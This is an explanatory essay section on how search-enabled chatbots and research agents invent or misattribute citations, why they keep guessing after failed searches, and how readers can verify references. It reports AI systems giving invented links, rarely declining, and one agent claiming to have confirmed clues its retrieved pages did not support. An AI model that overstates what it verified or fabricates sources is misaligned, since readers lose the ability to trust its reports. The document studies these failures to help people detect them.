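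Most of these errors don't appear to be invented cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The twenty examples they list all concern real cases, laws or articles. The closest to a fabricated reference is a made-up paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to a real bankruptcy rule. In several others, the tool said a court had decided the opposite of what it had decided. But they also mention another writer's report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025, which was still in the future, so retrieval may not have eliminated invented cases.

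All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But the Westlaw and Practical Law tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4 when they gave a direct answer, so part of their improvement came from answering fewer questions. GPT-4 was also told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

Better search would prevent only some of the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents.

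### Invented sources and unsupported claims

Later audits give a better idea of how often search-enabled systems cite sources that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. When a link didn't work, they searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy of the page. They classed the link as expired if they found one and as invented if they didn't.

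The share of invented links ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. Four OpenAI models together gave about 110 dead links, none of which had a copy in the archive. If those links had come from real search results, some should have led to pages that had since gone offline. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models were writing web addresses without drawing on what they had retrieved.

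Together, the two research agents in the test invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the other eight systems. Gemini's agent accounts for nearly all of this difference. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, so the comparison doesn't show that research agents in general invent more links.

Rao and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, but counting real pages that the archive never saved as invented would push the rates up. An invented link also doesn't always mean the reference is fabricated, since a chatbot can give the wrong address for a real article.

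They also gave three newer models a tool for testing links before they answered. The share of dead links, which had been between 5 and 16 percent, fell below 1 percent. By a separate count, 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which doesn't quite match, but the improvement is large on either count. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing flagged links.

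A working link shows only that a page exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, checked whether cited papers existed and whether they supported the claims. Nearly all the papers existed. A language model judged that, of 4,649 real citations, 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it, and 15.9 percent were to the wrong paper. A second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 percent. Both models read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper.

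*BizSage* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that write business research. One agent produced only five invented citations and another only two, but about 40 percent of the real works that one of them cited came from unrelated fields. The researchers found no invented citations among the 894 from their own system, but someone independent should confirm this. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited search chatbots and research agents and found citation accuracy of between 40 and 80 percent. The sources listed by Perplexity's research agent did not support 97.5 percent of its statements.

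Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista found that 39.8 percent of 400 references from free chatbots were wrong or fabricated, but they didn't record in the preprint whether the chatbots searched the web, so the study can't show whether search helps. The rate was 72 percent for Perplexity, which is built around search, so either it didn't search or searching didn't help. In the abstract of the journal version, they warn that results may differ as chatbots integrate web browsing more effectively.

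### When the search finds nothing

Kalai and colleagues argue that binary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. The reason is that a failed search makes a guess less likely to be right but rarely rules it out. Suppose a title the model half remembers has a 10 percent chance of being real, and that a search would find it 80 percent of the time if it were. After the search finds nothing, the chance that the title is real is

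(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

The failed search has cut the chance that the title is correct from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Under binary grading, giving the title would still score 0.022 on average, while answering "I found no such study" would score 0. With any confidence threshold above about 2 percent, the model should leave the title out.

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested what happens when the answer isn't in the documents being searched. It used 51 questions about one document, five of which had no answer in it. A system that retrieved passages by similarity of meaning answered four of those five anyway and declined 11 questions that it could have answered. A system that used a simple text search answered none of the five and never declined a question that had an answer. One possible reason is that a search by similarity always returns the nearest passages, while a search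 for exact words can find nothing. But five questions are far too few to rank the methods.

In a broader comparison, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding search raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0 percent but lowered their success at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8 percent. The drop was largest for questions that left out necessary context.

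This result fits the prediction that models keep guessing after a failed search. But the grading argument doesn't explain why they would decline to answer less often with search than without it, since the scoring rule is the same in both cases. It seems more likely that search results give a model related material to build an answer from. Neither experiment trained models under different scoring rules, so neither directly tests the effect of grading.

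Chatbots also rarely declined when the right page existed but they failed to find it. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) tested eight search chatbots by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article within the first three results. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the requests incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. These models are old by now, so the rates may no longer hold.

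*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) argues that a model tends to invent a document when the request implies that one exists, as "Give me a scholarly source" does. The evidence from the legal test is mixed. When Magesh and colleagues asked questions based on a legal mistake, the tools often corrected it, and accuracy was higher than on any other kind of question. But when they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by another judge. They suspect the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's name.

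Developers' instructions can also push a model toward giving an answer or toward admitting it found none. The prompt for *DAGent* (2026), a research agent, includes the line "Assume a discoverable answer exists and exhaust all reasonable avenues." It also forbids answers based on incomplete information, which leaves the agent with no good way to finish if the answer doesn't exist. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) uses a clearer instruction, telling models to answer "unknown" when the search results contain no evidence for an answer.

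### The Ismail and Abdelkader request with search on

A search for the two names will easily find pages about the opening of the Suez Canal, because Ismail hosted it and Abdelkader attended. Most of these pages are no use as sources on the two men's relationship. A chatbot could still write that Ismail invited the emir as a guest of honour and give a working link to the Fondation Napoléon's account, which doesn't support the claim because it leaves Abdelkader out of its list of guests.

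Kilali's 2020 article on the canal is a much better result, because it discusses how Ismail treated the emir. The chatbot would have to open it, since the title mentions only Abdelkader and the canal. It would also have to notice the problem with the footnote on the icy reception. A good answer might read:

> I searched in English, French and Arabic and found no book or article devoted to Ismail's relationship with Abdelkader. The closest is Kilali's 2020 article on the emir's part in the Suez Canal, which I have read. Kilali writes that Ismail was jealous of the emir's popularity and received him coldly in 1869. The footnote for the cold reception cites a writer whose book came out two years earlier, so I would trace the claim before using it. The other pages I opened describe the canal's opening but not how the two men got on. I may have missed theses, archives and journals that aren't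 online.

A chatbot should claim to have read an article only if it has. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an essay on a nineteenth-century conflict from clues about its author. The agent correctly named an essay on the Crimean War. But it also reported that it had confirmed every clue, including the author's seven talks on the siege of Leningrad, although the pages it had retrieved didn't fully support that claim. A reader who checked only the title would have no reason to doubt the rest.

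### How to check a reference

The quickest first step is to search a library catalogue for the exact title in quotation marks. WorldCat combines the catalogues of thousands of libraries, and the French national library's catalogue is good for older works on Algeria and Egypt. If the title doesn't appear, the next step is to search for the author's name with one distinctive word, in several spellings. A search for Churchill and "Abdel Kader" would find his *Life of Abdel Kader* but not the invented *Abdel Kader at the Court of Cairo*. For an article, it helps to check the journal's contents page for that volume.

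Evidence that a reference exists should be a catalogue record, a publisher's page or the work itself. Another paper's bibliography isn't enough, because its author may have copied the same invented reference.

If the reference has an identifier, the reader should look that up too. A DOI entered at doi.org should lead to an article with the same title and authors. A working link isn't enough, since many of the false DOIs in the mental health reviews led to real articles on other subjects. Modern books usually have an ISBN, which works in most catalogues, but a book from 1934, such as Douin's, won't have been published with one.

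Large audits have used both kinds of check. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the audit in *The Lancet* started from identifiers, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues matched titles. Automatic checkers can save time, but they make mistakes. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which uses a single index, missed six of 100 fabricated citations.

A reference may be real even if a search doesn't find it, especially if it is to an old book or an article in a small Arabic journal. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches of databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the web had failed to find it and it contained details that could be shown to be false. A reader without the time for this can leave the reference out or ask a librarian.

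Finally, the reader has to open the work and find the passage. In a digital copy, this can mean searching for both men's names and reading the pages where they appear together. Kilali's article on Louis-Philippe would pass every catalogue check but fail this one. If the passage supports the claim, its footnote may also be worth following, as the one about the icy reception shows.
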